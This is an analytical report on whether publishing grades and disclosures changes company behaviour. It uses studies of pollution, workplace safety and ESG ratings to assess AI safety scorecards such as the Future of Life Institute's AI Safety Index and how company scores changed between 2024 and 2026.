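The US Toxics Release Inventory, the most famous programme of this kind, has required industrial plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. Tomar notes that researchers often credit it with a dramatic fall in toxic emissions, but the evidence is weaker than that reputation suggests. The fall was in the quantities that plants reported, and because the inventory covered plants across the whole country at once, researchers have no obvious comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990,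 which would have forced some cuts anyway.

Another problem is that plants have to report a chemical only if they handle more than a set amount of it. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report, and 2,000 pounds disappear from the national total even though the plant may still release nearly as much. Readers can't tell from the national totals whether a reduction is real or only apparent. *What Do We Really Know* (2008) used data from a separate Massachusetts programme to examine how such thresholds affect the conclusions people draw.

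Reporting thresholds also leave out the companies that matter most for the question of slippage. A plant that handles very little of a chemical isn't in the inventory, so its releases could grow for years before anyone noticed. Tomar cites research describing how journalists and environmentalists fixated on the worst performers, so a plant in the cleaner half had little to gain or lose from its figures.

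### Which of these conditions does AI safety lack?

The four programmes with the best evidence have some features in common, but no feature in this table is clearly present in all of them.

| Published record | Legal limit on the conduct? | Penalty? | Who could act on it? | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violations | Yes | Fines | Workers, especially where unions are strong | Government inspectors |
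| Mine safety | Yes | Fines | Investors | Inspectors' citations and injury reports |
| Drinking water | Yes | Possible enforcement | Customers, though few can switch | Suppliers' samples, passed on by states |
| Greenhouse gases | No | Only for failing to report properly | Legislators | Companies' own reports, with EPA checks |
| AI safety comparisons | For little of what they cover | Rarely | Customers, staff and legislators | Mostly company documents and surveys |

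A legal limit gives readers an absolute standard, a level of practice set by what safety requires, whatever other companies do. An employer who reads that a neighbour has broken the rules doesn't conclude that the rules have become looser. The limit also restricts how far a good performer can slip before it breaks the law. AI companies have begun to face legal deadlines for publishing safety frameworks, but most of what a scorecard marks has no legal limit like the maximum level of arsenic in water. A leading AI company could therefore cut back a long way without breaking any rule, so the lack of visible slippage in regulated industries is only weak reassurance about AI.

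Penalties seem to matter less than one might expect. Johnson compared the neighbours of employers whose fines were nearly identical, so the fines can't explain why a press release made such a difference. The neighbours also weren't just learning what OSHA was cracking down on, because they reduced the violations named in the release and other violations by the same amount. The greenhouse gas programme had no penalty for emitting. The prospect of future rules may explain the cuts there, since they were about 5 percentage points larger at facilities in states whose senators supported climate legislation. AI companies face a similar prospect in the bills before Congress, and a scorecard may have more influence while such bills look likely to pass.

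In Johnson's study, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres if unions in the area were strong, but had no effect if they were weak. Strongly unionised areas differ from others in many ways, but the result suggests that publicity gave workers an argument that only some had the power to use. AI engineers have leverage even without a union because they are hard to replace. But workers in a dangerous factory are protecting themselves, while the people at risk from a careless AI company are mostly outsiders.

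This explanation doesn't fit the water suppliers well. Their customers couldn't easily go elsewhere, and suppliers didn't respond more when those customers were richer or better educated. Baker and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that having to publish led suppliers to learn and to improve their processes. Similarly, filling in a public survey could make executives at an AI company notice that nobody was responsible for a particular risk. But private reporting alone may not be enough. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions during the two years when facilities measured their greenhouse gases but the results weren't published.

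All of the measures could be faked. Earlier research found that some water suppliers sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations, and federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only about three-quarters of health violations to the national database. Baker and colleagues tested for one kind of gaming, in which a supplier trades a violation that customers notice for one they don't. Adding disinfectant kills more microbes, for example, but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no sign that suppliers were making this trade.

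AI safety comparisons are more exposed to gaming because reviewers mostly grade what companies write about themselves. A company can add a paragraph to its safety framework in an afternoon. Faking good results on tests like FAR.AI's attacks on safeguards would be harder. But those tests cover only the safeguards on a released model, so a company could pass them while neglecting precautions that outsiders can't test, such as controls on the models it uses internally.

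## How do companies respond to being graded against each other?

With a grade, readers don't have to judge for themselves whether a dozen violations in a published record is a lot, and customers and staff can quickly see which companies are doing better. Grades should therefore put more pressure on a company than the record alone, but they also give it a target that it may be able to hit without doing what the grader wanted.

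### Grades for investors

Much of the evidence comes from KLD Research & Analytics, which began rating large American companies for socially conscious investors in the early 1990s. KLD listed each company's environmental "strengths", such as recycling, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste. In 2001 it expanded its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed companies, and in 2003 it added the next 2,000. Companies didn't choose to be rated, so researchers could study the newly rated ones without worrying that only the greenest had signed up.

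Chatterji and Toffel's *How firms respond to being rated* (2010) found that newly rated companies with poor environmental grades tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better grades or none. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Regression to the mean could produce a similar gap if KLD, the rating agency, happened to rate some companies in a year when their emissions were unusually high.

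Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 to see whether a company also reacts when KLD rates its competitors. When the share of rated competitors was one percentage point higher, a company's emissions were about 6.6 percent lower on average. But the response depended on the company's own grade and industry. The table shows how emissions changed as KLD rated more of a company's competitors.

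| Company's own grade | Strong competition | Weak competition | Heavy regulation | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Fell | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| None | No clear change | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |

The directions of the effects in this table are more believable than their sizes. Taken literally, 6.6 percent per point means that a 20-point rise in the share of rated competitors goes with a 74 percent fall in emissions. The researchers used the logarithm of emissions, which gives small polluters a lot of influence. A drop from 1,000 pounds to zero counts ten times as much as a drop from a million pounds to half a million, and some companies' recorded emissions can reach zero just by falling below a reporting threshold. Poorly graded companies supplied only about 70 of the 854 observations,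 and the researchers split those by competition and by regulation.

The study measures how many competitors had grades, not what the grades were. Most grades were neutral, though, and poor ones outnumbered good ones by more than two to one throughout the period. So when more competitors were rated, there was usually more published evidence of mediocrity, yet emissions still fell. Companies with good, mixed or neutral grades also reduced their emissions compared with unrated companies, so the better performers don't seem to have relaxed as a group.

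The poorly graded companies, which a publisher most wants to influence, responded only where customers could switch to a competitor or regulators were already watching. AI companies compete hard, like the companies that responded, but face few rules, like those that didn't. The results for unrated companies are less encouraging, so a scorecard that covers nine AI companies may do little to influence a tenth unless that company expects to be regulated or to be graded next.

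KLD's criticism was also more informative than its praise. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel) found that companies with more "concerns" had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, while "strengths" did not accurately predict either. If the same is true of AI, a company's bad marks may predict its future conduct better than its good ones.

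### Indonesia's five colours

In the early 1990s, Indonesia's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, was too weak to control industrial pollution. It had never fined anyone, and the authorities lost 90 percent of their environmental and health cases in court. So in June 1995 it began a programme called PROPER, which gave one of five colour ratings to factories that polluted rivers.

| Colour | What it meant |
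|---|---|
| Black | Almost no effort to control pollution |
| Red | Some effort, but pollution above the legal limit and too little reporting |
| Blue | Pollution within the legal limit and reasonably frequent reporting |
| Green | Pollution at half the limit or less, with good maintenance and environmental work |
| Gold | Pollution below 5 percent of the limit, with clean technology and little waste |

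BAPEDAL chose 187 large polluters and privately told each one its colour. It warned them that it would publish updated colours in December, which gave them six months to improve. It then released the results one industry at a time to keep the press interested. It also issued a one-page checklist on each plant's performance, and some managers later said the checklist had made them aware of problems at their own plants.

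*Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) tracked the 168 plants that BAPEDAL rated in every main round. By July 1997, the share complying with the law had risen from 35 to 52 percent.

| Colour in June 1995 | Plants | Black in July 1997 | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Red | 103 | 3 | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| Blue | 55 | 0 | 16 | 34 | 5 |
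| Green | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the third row, 16 of the 55 blue plants fell to red. This resembles the slippage that critics of scorecards fear, but competitors' grades can't have caused the early drops, because 17 of the blue plants had already fallen to red or black by December 1995, before BAPEDAL published any plant's colour. Some of those plants may have been reassured by the blue rating they received privately, or their pollution may have fluctuated around the legal limit.

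To separate the programme's effect from such fluctuations, García López and colleagues compared pollution concentrations in wastewater from rated and unrated plants, before and after June 1995. The programme led plants with poor records to cut their concentrations by about a third. For plants with good records, the estimates imply a fall of about a fifth, after a delay. In some shorter periods that fall was not statistically significant, but the estimates never showed a rise. Unlike most research on pollution records, this study reports a separate result for the better performers, and it shows no sign that they got worse.

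This evidence has its own weaknesses. Only 15 unrated plants with good records were available for comparison. Around half of the readings from plants with good records came from the plants themselves. On one of the two measures, the plants' readings were 24 percent lower than the authorities' readings, although the researchers allowed for this. A plant can also lower the concentration of its pollution by adding water, but water use appears to have grown by only about 10 percent. As in the study of mines, the comparison group could also read what was published.

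Even so, PROPER comes closer to an AI scorecard than the workplace-safety press releases do, because it publicised misconduct that was normal. The first published round showed that 58 percent of these plants were breaking the law on pollution, yet the rated plants improved. One likely reason is that a blue rating meant obeying the law, however many plants were rated red, and AI scorecards mostly lack such a fixed standard.

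Foreign-owned plants were more likely than private Indonesian ones to improve after a bad colour. *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (García, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) covered 145 of the plants. Seven of the eight red plants with foreign owners had improved by July 1997, compared with 25 of the 72 owned by private Indonesian companies. After controlling for other differences, foreign ownership raised the chance of improving by 35 percentage points. Foreign companies had better access to technology and credit, while local ones had political connections that protected them. Foreign parent companies may also have learned from the published colours what their managers in Indonesia were doing. The comparison rests on very few foreign plants, but it suggests that an AI company with powerful allies in government may find a bad grade easier to ignore.

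### Did companies stop at the pass mark?

Of the 109 plants that started out black or red, 44 had reached blue by July 1997 and only one had reached green. García and colleagues concluded that the pressure to improve seemed to weaken once a plant had taken the first steps. They also noted that each colour covers a wide range of pollution levels, so a plant may cut its pollution only enough to earn the colour it wants. Cost is another explanation, because plants make the cheapest cuts first, and a green rating required them to halve their pollution again after meeting the legal limit. The programme's director, Nabiel Makarim, had expected shame to work better than praise in Indonesia. If he was right, blue plants had little reason to go further.

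The programme's later history fits this pattern. PROPER collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, by which time many plants had slipped, and the government revived it in 2002 with broader criteria. About 10 percent of rated companies earned green or gold in 2019, according to figures in *Evaluation of PROPER (business performance rating on environmental management) in Indonesia* (Hadi, Prabawani and colleagues, 2025). The share was 8 percent in 2023 and, by the counts in Petromindo's *PROPER Awards*, 7 percent in 2024. The rules partly explain this. A company must earn blue three times in a row before it can try for green, and green three times in a row before it can try for gold, so recent entrants can't earn either rating.

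The share that met the legal standard also fell, from 85 percent in 2019 to 69 percent in 2023. Hadi and colleagues attribute this to newcomers who didn't know the requirements, since the number of participants rose from 2,045 to 3,694. That is plausible, but the published totals don't show how individual companies changed, so compliance may also have declined among those that had been in the programme for years.

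Companies can now benefit from a good colour, because many Indonesian banks want borrowers to have one. *The value relevance of environmental performance* studied 60 listed companies between 2002 and 2012 and linked good ratings to higher share prices, but found no such link for bad ratings. Makarim's theory would predict the opposite if investors were the main audience. The result is only a correlation, and profitable companies may find it easier to afford clean factories.

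Good grades can also lead companies that exceed the pass mark to fall back to it. In one of its early ratings, KLD classed companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5 percent of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. Lewis and Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the companies below the line did not respond, but those that KLD called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of more than 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent. The gap between the two groups had existed for many years before the rating, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

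An average of about 1.5 percent suggests that a fair number of these companies went below the line, whereas companies that only wanted to keep the label cheaply would have stayed just above it. Lewis and Carlos think managers were trying to avoid the label, because investors at the time believed that a company should maximise returns to shareholders. They also found that analysts and institutional investors penalised companies with favourable ratings, but reacted much more slowly than the companies did.

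This is a boomerang effect among good performers, but it doesn't depend on anyone learning that bad practice is common. An AI company that tops a safety ranking could react the same way if its investors take the grade as a sign that it is too slow or spends too much. A publisher can't prevent this by condemning the industry average, because an important audience disapproves of the behaviour the publisher is praising.

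### Better grades without better practice

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose. Because more lenient inspections could also have raised scores, they checked hospital records too, and found that food-poisoning admissions fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The result made hygiene grades a standard example of successful disclosure.

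Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in hospital admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more and better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so admissions were unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. The same method also found an "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The fall in admissions is therefore no longer evidence that the grades worked, though they may still have done some good.

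Researchers can count hospital admissions to study the effects of restaurant grading, but AI scorecards have no equivalent measure because the worst accidents they are meant to prevent have not happened. If AI grades rise, it will be hard to tell whether companies have become safer, graders have become more generous, or companies have learned what graders look for.

American law schools show how far such learning can go. At first they denounced the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, as Sharkey and Bromley recount from research by Espeland and Sauder. But applicants and employers relied on the rankings, so schools did whatever would improve their position, even where the benefit to students was doubtful. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes schools moving applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes, whose scores the ranking didn't count, and temporarily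 hiring their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

The schools had strong reasons to do this even if they thought the ranking was foolish, because a school that refused would fall behind those that did it. This kind of imitation doesn't require anyone to believe the practice is right. An AI company could likewise publish a longer safety framework because its rivals' frameworks scored higher, and all the frameworks could grow longer without the companies changing how they test their models.

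Companies don't always game their ratings. The share of companies with good or mixed grades from KLD fell from 11.5 percent in 2001 to 4.7 percent in 2004, and emissions fell too. Sharkey and Bromley argue that if companies had been manipulating the ratings, their grades would have improved while emissions stayed the same. KLD was adding smaller companies during those years, so the trend doesn't show how individual companies' grades changed, but there is no sign of grade inflation. PROPER is harder to judge. The number of gold awards tripled between 2019 and 2023, when assessors had too many candidates to visit them all and check their reports. Some of those awards may reflect better reporting rather than better performance, and nobody can tell how many.

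### Raters who disagree

*Expert Critics, Rankings, and Review Aggregators* (Sharkey, Hsu and Kovács, 2022) describes how companies now often face several raters at once. Having several raters would make gaming harder if they agreed about what good performance is. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) tests how closely six agencies agree when they rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings always moved together and 0 that they were unrelated.

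The paper traced 56 percent of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing in different ways, 38 percent to their covering different things, and only 6 percent to the weight they gave each topic. So the agencies mostly disagreed about facts that a common method of measurement might have settled.

An average correlation of 0.54 means that only 54 percent of the variation in one agency's ratings comes from a judgment all the agencies share, assuming the rest is that agency's own error and all the agencies are equally reliable. Averaging three agencies' ratings raises the shared portion to 78 percent, because their separate errors partly cancel out. But agencies that all rely on the same company reports will also share some errors, which averaging won't remove.

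Disagreement among raters weakens the incentive to improve. A company that spends money on a real precaution may improve only one of its ratings, while a company that does nothing can advertise its highest rating. Disagreement also makes the injunctive norm less clear, because a manager who gets a B from one rater and an F from another learns little about what anyone expects.

Some disagreement between raters is useful, however. The Future of Life Institute grades how a company is run, while FAR.AI attacks the safeguards on the company's models. A company could do well on one and badly on the other without either rater being wrong. Such differences are a problem mainly when both results have the same label, such as "safety", and readers assume they measure the same thing.

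### A fixed standard or a curve?

KLD's threshold for generosity and PROPER's colour ratings are absolute standards, so every company could pass or every company could fail. In a ranking, one law school can rise only if another falls. The choice between absolute standards and rankings matters a great deal if people treat common behaviour as a guide to their own.

If five AI companies score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 out of 100 for their precautions, grading on a curve gives the top company an A. If every score then falls by 10 points, the ranking doesn't change, so the leader keeps its A with 50. Under a fixed pass mark of 55, the leader would go from passing to failing. A curve makes the industry's own behaviour the standard, so when the descriptive norm falls, a company can do less and still earn approval.

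One advantage of grading on a curve is that a company in a close race has to keep improving to hold its place, whereas a company that has reached a fixed pass mark can stop, as many blue-rated factories seem to have done. A grader with a fixed standard can restore some of that pressure by raising the standard, as PROPER did when it built innovation into its criteria in 2013 and added a requirement to deal with natural disasters in 2020. Grades may then drop only because the standard is harder to meet, so the grader needs to score companies against both the old and new standards for at least one round.

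The number of grades also matters. BAPEDAL considered rating plants only on whether they obeyed the law, but decided that this would be unfair to plants that narrowly missed the limit and to those that did far better than it required. It would also have given the worst plants nothing to gain from a partial clean-up. With five colours, a plant rated black, the worst colour, could improve its rating without meeting the legal limit, and four of the six black plants had done so within six months.

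At the top of the scale, no plant earned gold between 1995 and 1998, and only about 2 percent of rated companies did in 2024. An empty top grade shows that even the leaders can still improve. But a grade that a company can reach before the next edition probably has more effect on its budget, and for most of the Indonesian factories that grade was blue.

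## What do AI safety scorecards publish, and have scores risen?

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024, is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to Indonesia's colour ratings. Most of the alternatives are narrower or out of date.

| Comparison | Who grades | Main evidence | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Company documents, press reports, benchmarks and a survey | July 2026 |
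| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI, a research nonprofit | Companies' safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers led from Stanford | What companies disclose about their models | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone | Public information about leading companies | September 2025 |

All four score companies against criteria, not on a curve, though readers can turn any of them into a ranking.

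SaferAI looks at how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds for acting on them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. Its researchers describe the method in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve frameworks between 8 and 35 percent on 65 criteria. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent, so about half of what SaferAI asks for was already in use somewhere.

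The Transparency Index scores what companies tell the public about matters such as training data and computing power. The average score out of 100 was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the 18-point fall doesn't measure how much more secretive a typical company became. The largest developers scored in the middle. The Stanford team guesses that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. Many of Indonesia's blue-rated factories seem to have behaved the same way.

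Other observers have kept simpler tallies. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising among other things to publish safety frameworks. Trackers list which of them have done so, but count a vague framework the same as a careful one.

In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition of its Index as current. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a new project that makes a different kind of comparison, of how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst.

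### How the Index arrives at a grade

The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators), such as whether outsiders test a model before its release
- **Current harms** (9), such as benchmark results and the company's record of serious incidents
- **Safety frameworks** (4), based on SaferAI's criteria
- **Existential safety** (4), meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
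- **Governance and accountability** (4), mostly about protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing** (10), including the company's stance on regulation

The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the material into grading sheets by domain and gave these to the seven reviewers. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

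The published letter grades are consistent with rounding down. Anthropic scored 2.66 and got a C+, because a B- starts at 2.7. No company got above a C+, but another 0.04 points would have given Anthropic a B-. In the same edition, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

Because the domains count equally, a typical governance indicator carries two and a half times the weight of a typical information-sharing one, although reviewers can weigh the indicators within a domain as they like. The Future of Life Institute tells reviewers to grade against absolute standards and gives them a grading scale. It also shows them the relevant laws, but only as background. The absolute standard still depends heavily on what each reviewer thinks a C requires.

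The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. Its Index leaves out some precautions. For example, it doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

The highest grade for existential safety in the July edition was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI received. Google DeepMind received a D and every other company an F. These grades appear in the tables of the two-page summary and the full report, and again in the full report's chapter on the domain. However, the web page, the summary and the full report all contain the sentence "No company exceeds C-", which is true but suggests that at least one company earned a C-.

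### Have scores risen?

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
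| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Average of the first six* | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The averages, which cover only the six companies in every edition, rose for a year and then slipped. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved.

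The gap between the leading companies' scores and the rest has widened. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 0.83 points more on average than Meta, Z.ai and xAI. By July 2026 the gap was 1.37 points. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about scorecards, that companies will settle towards the published average, to the extent that the scores track what companies do.

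Comparisons of scores over time are not very reliable because the institute changed what it measures. It dropped two tests of how well models resist attack after July 2025, and later added indicators on serious incidents and military use. It also moved lobbying from governance to information sharing, so even a domain that kept its name may not cover the same things.

The review panel has also changed every time. If one of seven reviewers were replaced by someone who graded every company a full letter lower in every domain, each company's overall score would fall by 0.14. By comparison, Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 points between July 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's by 0.18 and Google DeepMind's by 0.25. One reviewer can shift a score by more than 0.14, because not every reviewer grades every domain. Comparing only the grades of the four reviewers who have served on all four panels would be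 much more informative.

DeepSeek's scores look particularly odd. In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric" because it rewarded self-regulation and openness, which are less common in Chinese companies. For the next edition, it gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and added two people to the panel, one of them based in Beijing. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02. Seven months later, reviewers still had the guide, but two had left, another had joined, and DeepSeek's score had fallen to 0.47. A change in the grading seems a more likely explanation for at least part of this swing than DeepSeek becoming much safer and then losing most of the gain.

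Adding a company can also lower the industry average even if no company's practices have changed. The average score across all companies in each edition fell from 1.56 to 1.27 between December 2025 and July 2026, and 0.12 of that drop came from including Mistral for the first time.

Finally, Meta, which gained most in July 2026, answered the survey after skipping the two previous editions. xAI, one of the two companies that lost most, had always answered but stopped. Its biggest falls were in governance and information sharing, where the survey supplies much of the evidence, so a good part of its fall may come from disclosing less. xAI may also have become more careless, and its chatbot Grok was involved in a scandal over sexualised images of minors. But the scandal can't have lowered xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F in the previous edition.

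### What a manager would learn from the reports

Six of the nine key findings in the July 2026 report describe a weakness that several companies share. One begins "Inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one." Another is that even the leaders are retreating from earlier commitments, a reference to their weakened pledges to pause development. These findings convey descriptive norms, and the word "even" makes the second one worse, because a mid-ranked company learns from it that the rivals it might look up to are weakening their commitments.

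The disapproval is clear, but it is expressed mostly through adjectives such as "inadequate" or "weak". None of the nine findings states what a company should do, although the last one implies it by listing what safety frameworks lack. A manager who reads only the first page therefore learns a lot about common practice but little about what is required. Explicit demands appear later, in the recommendations for each company and in a conclusion that calls for pledges to pause regardless of what competitors do.

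The July 2025 edition, by contrast, recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard", which made clear that a competitor had already done so. The 2026 recommendations don't name a competitor to match on anything. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who served on the first panel, had seen such comparisons as one of the project's main benefits. He said evaluations like the Index can highlight good practices and "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches", according to the Future of Life Institute.

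Most people who hear about the grades will see only a headline. Some headlines describe weak practice as industry-wide, such as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) and the Axios headline about companies retreating from their pledges. Others name offenders, as the headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, did with Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. If the workplace-safety press releases are any guide, naming exceptional offenders is the safer approach, but three of eight companies is a large share to present as exceptions.

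Experts can make low grades seem normal without meaning to. After the first edition, John McDermid, who directs the University of York's centre for the safety of autonomous systems, explained why the low scores were "not unexpected" (*CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, 2024). He may well have been right, but his explanation could give some comfort to executives whose companies had just received a D.

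Coverage can also present a mediocre grade as praise. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, an article about Anthropic's reported link to a missile strike on an Iranian girls' school, Krishan (2026) called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The panel had given the company a C+ and criticised its military work. Reviewers had warned that companies might advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

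### Did the criticism change anything?

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed improvements that it thought companies could make "with relatively modest effort." Later editions of its scorecard show whether companies made some of these improvements.

| Request in July 2025 | Companies | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of theirs. xAI had not published one. |
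| Strengthen a draft safety framework | xAI | xAI had published a final version, but nothing in it tied danger thresholds to release decisions. |
| Publish a safety framework | Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Neither had. |
| Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Meta had run more tests. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's and little to assess at the other two. |
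| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling human-level AI | All seven | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three. |

Companies mostly did the things that a few people could do at a desk. The most demanding request, which applied to everybody, got nowhere.

Whistleblowing policies are the best evidence that the Index had an effect, because it recommended that four companies publish one and three moved in that direction within a year. But some of this change may be due to SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that includes protection for whistleblowers, which passed between the July and December 2025 editions. OpenAI had published its policy, which was the model for the others, after journalists exposed the harsh terms it imposed on departing staff. So press exposure of OpenAI may have started the process, and the Index may have helped it spread.

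Anthropic has not kept up two practices that earned it credit in the Index. The July 2025 edition praised it for running a trial with human participants to see whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and for not training its models on users' conversations. No other company in the Index did either. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to train on users' conversations by default. In December, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment had no human trial. In July 2026, no company had run one for the models under review.

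We would expect these changes if a leader learned from a scorecard that it was alone and gave up the practices that set it apart, but we would also expect them without a scorecard. Conversations are valuable training data, Anthropic could read its competitors' privacy policies, and a company may run an expensive trial for one model and not repeat it for the next. No evidence links either decision to the Index. Anthropic's overall score in the Index still rose from 2.64 to 2.67, and its grade for risk assessment rose from a C+ to a B despite the missing trial.

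The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, points to survey participation as a sign that companies care. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December, and five of nine in July 2026, so participation has stopped growing. Answering is also one of the indicators, so a company can improve its grade by filling in the form. This suggests that at least five companies care enough about the grade to spend some staff time on it, but we can't infer whether they would delay a product for it.

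Tegmark also claims that the survey already influences discussions inside companies. This is plausible and would be easy to support with an internal email proposing a new safeguard because of a grade, or a former employee's account of such a discussion. The institute hasn't published evidence of this kind.

The Transparency Index provides stronger evidence, though of a smaller effect. For its May 2024 edition, the Stanford team asked developers to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed information that had not been public on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Grading clearly led them to disclose more. But the later drop in the average score suggests that the increase may not have lasted, and a company can disclose a practice without improving it.

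None of these scorecards has a comparison group. The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly because their models are among the most capable, so the ones it leaves out are smaller, poorer and less scrutinized by others. Comparing graded companies with ungraded ones would therefore reflect differences in size more than the effect of grading. A better test would check whether graded companies improved more on practices the Index had asked for than on equally easy ones it hadn't mentioned. An outside researcher could attempt this because the grading sheets are public, but would first have to judge which improvements were equally easy.

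### Is the grading fair?

Mistral, which ranked last, argues that the Index misunderstands its business. It told Axios that its models are open weight, so the companies that use them can add the safety controls they need. It also said it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

This complaint is fair on some points. One indicator measures whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance, and an open-weight developer can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as anyone else. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and they all scored higher. Mistral's argument also relies on the people who modify a model wanting it to be safe, but a criminal could remove controls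 instead of adding them.

Open-weight models did poorly in the tracker that Whitehead describes, which suggests that their low grades aren't only due to missing paperwork. However, testing a model as released leaves out any controls customers would add, so Mistral could object to this result as well.

Mistral's leaders don't seem to share the graders' view of responsible conduct. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate about AI safety a cover for his rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down. He was talking about the debate in general rather than the Index, but leaders who think this way are unlikely to feel much shame about an F.

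A second objection is that the judges are campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, who has been on every panel, runs an advocacy group that lobbies for regulation. Critics can also object to one of the Index's ten indicators for information sharing, which is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute issued that statement itself, and a company could disagree with the statement while running excellent safety tests.

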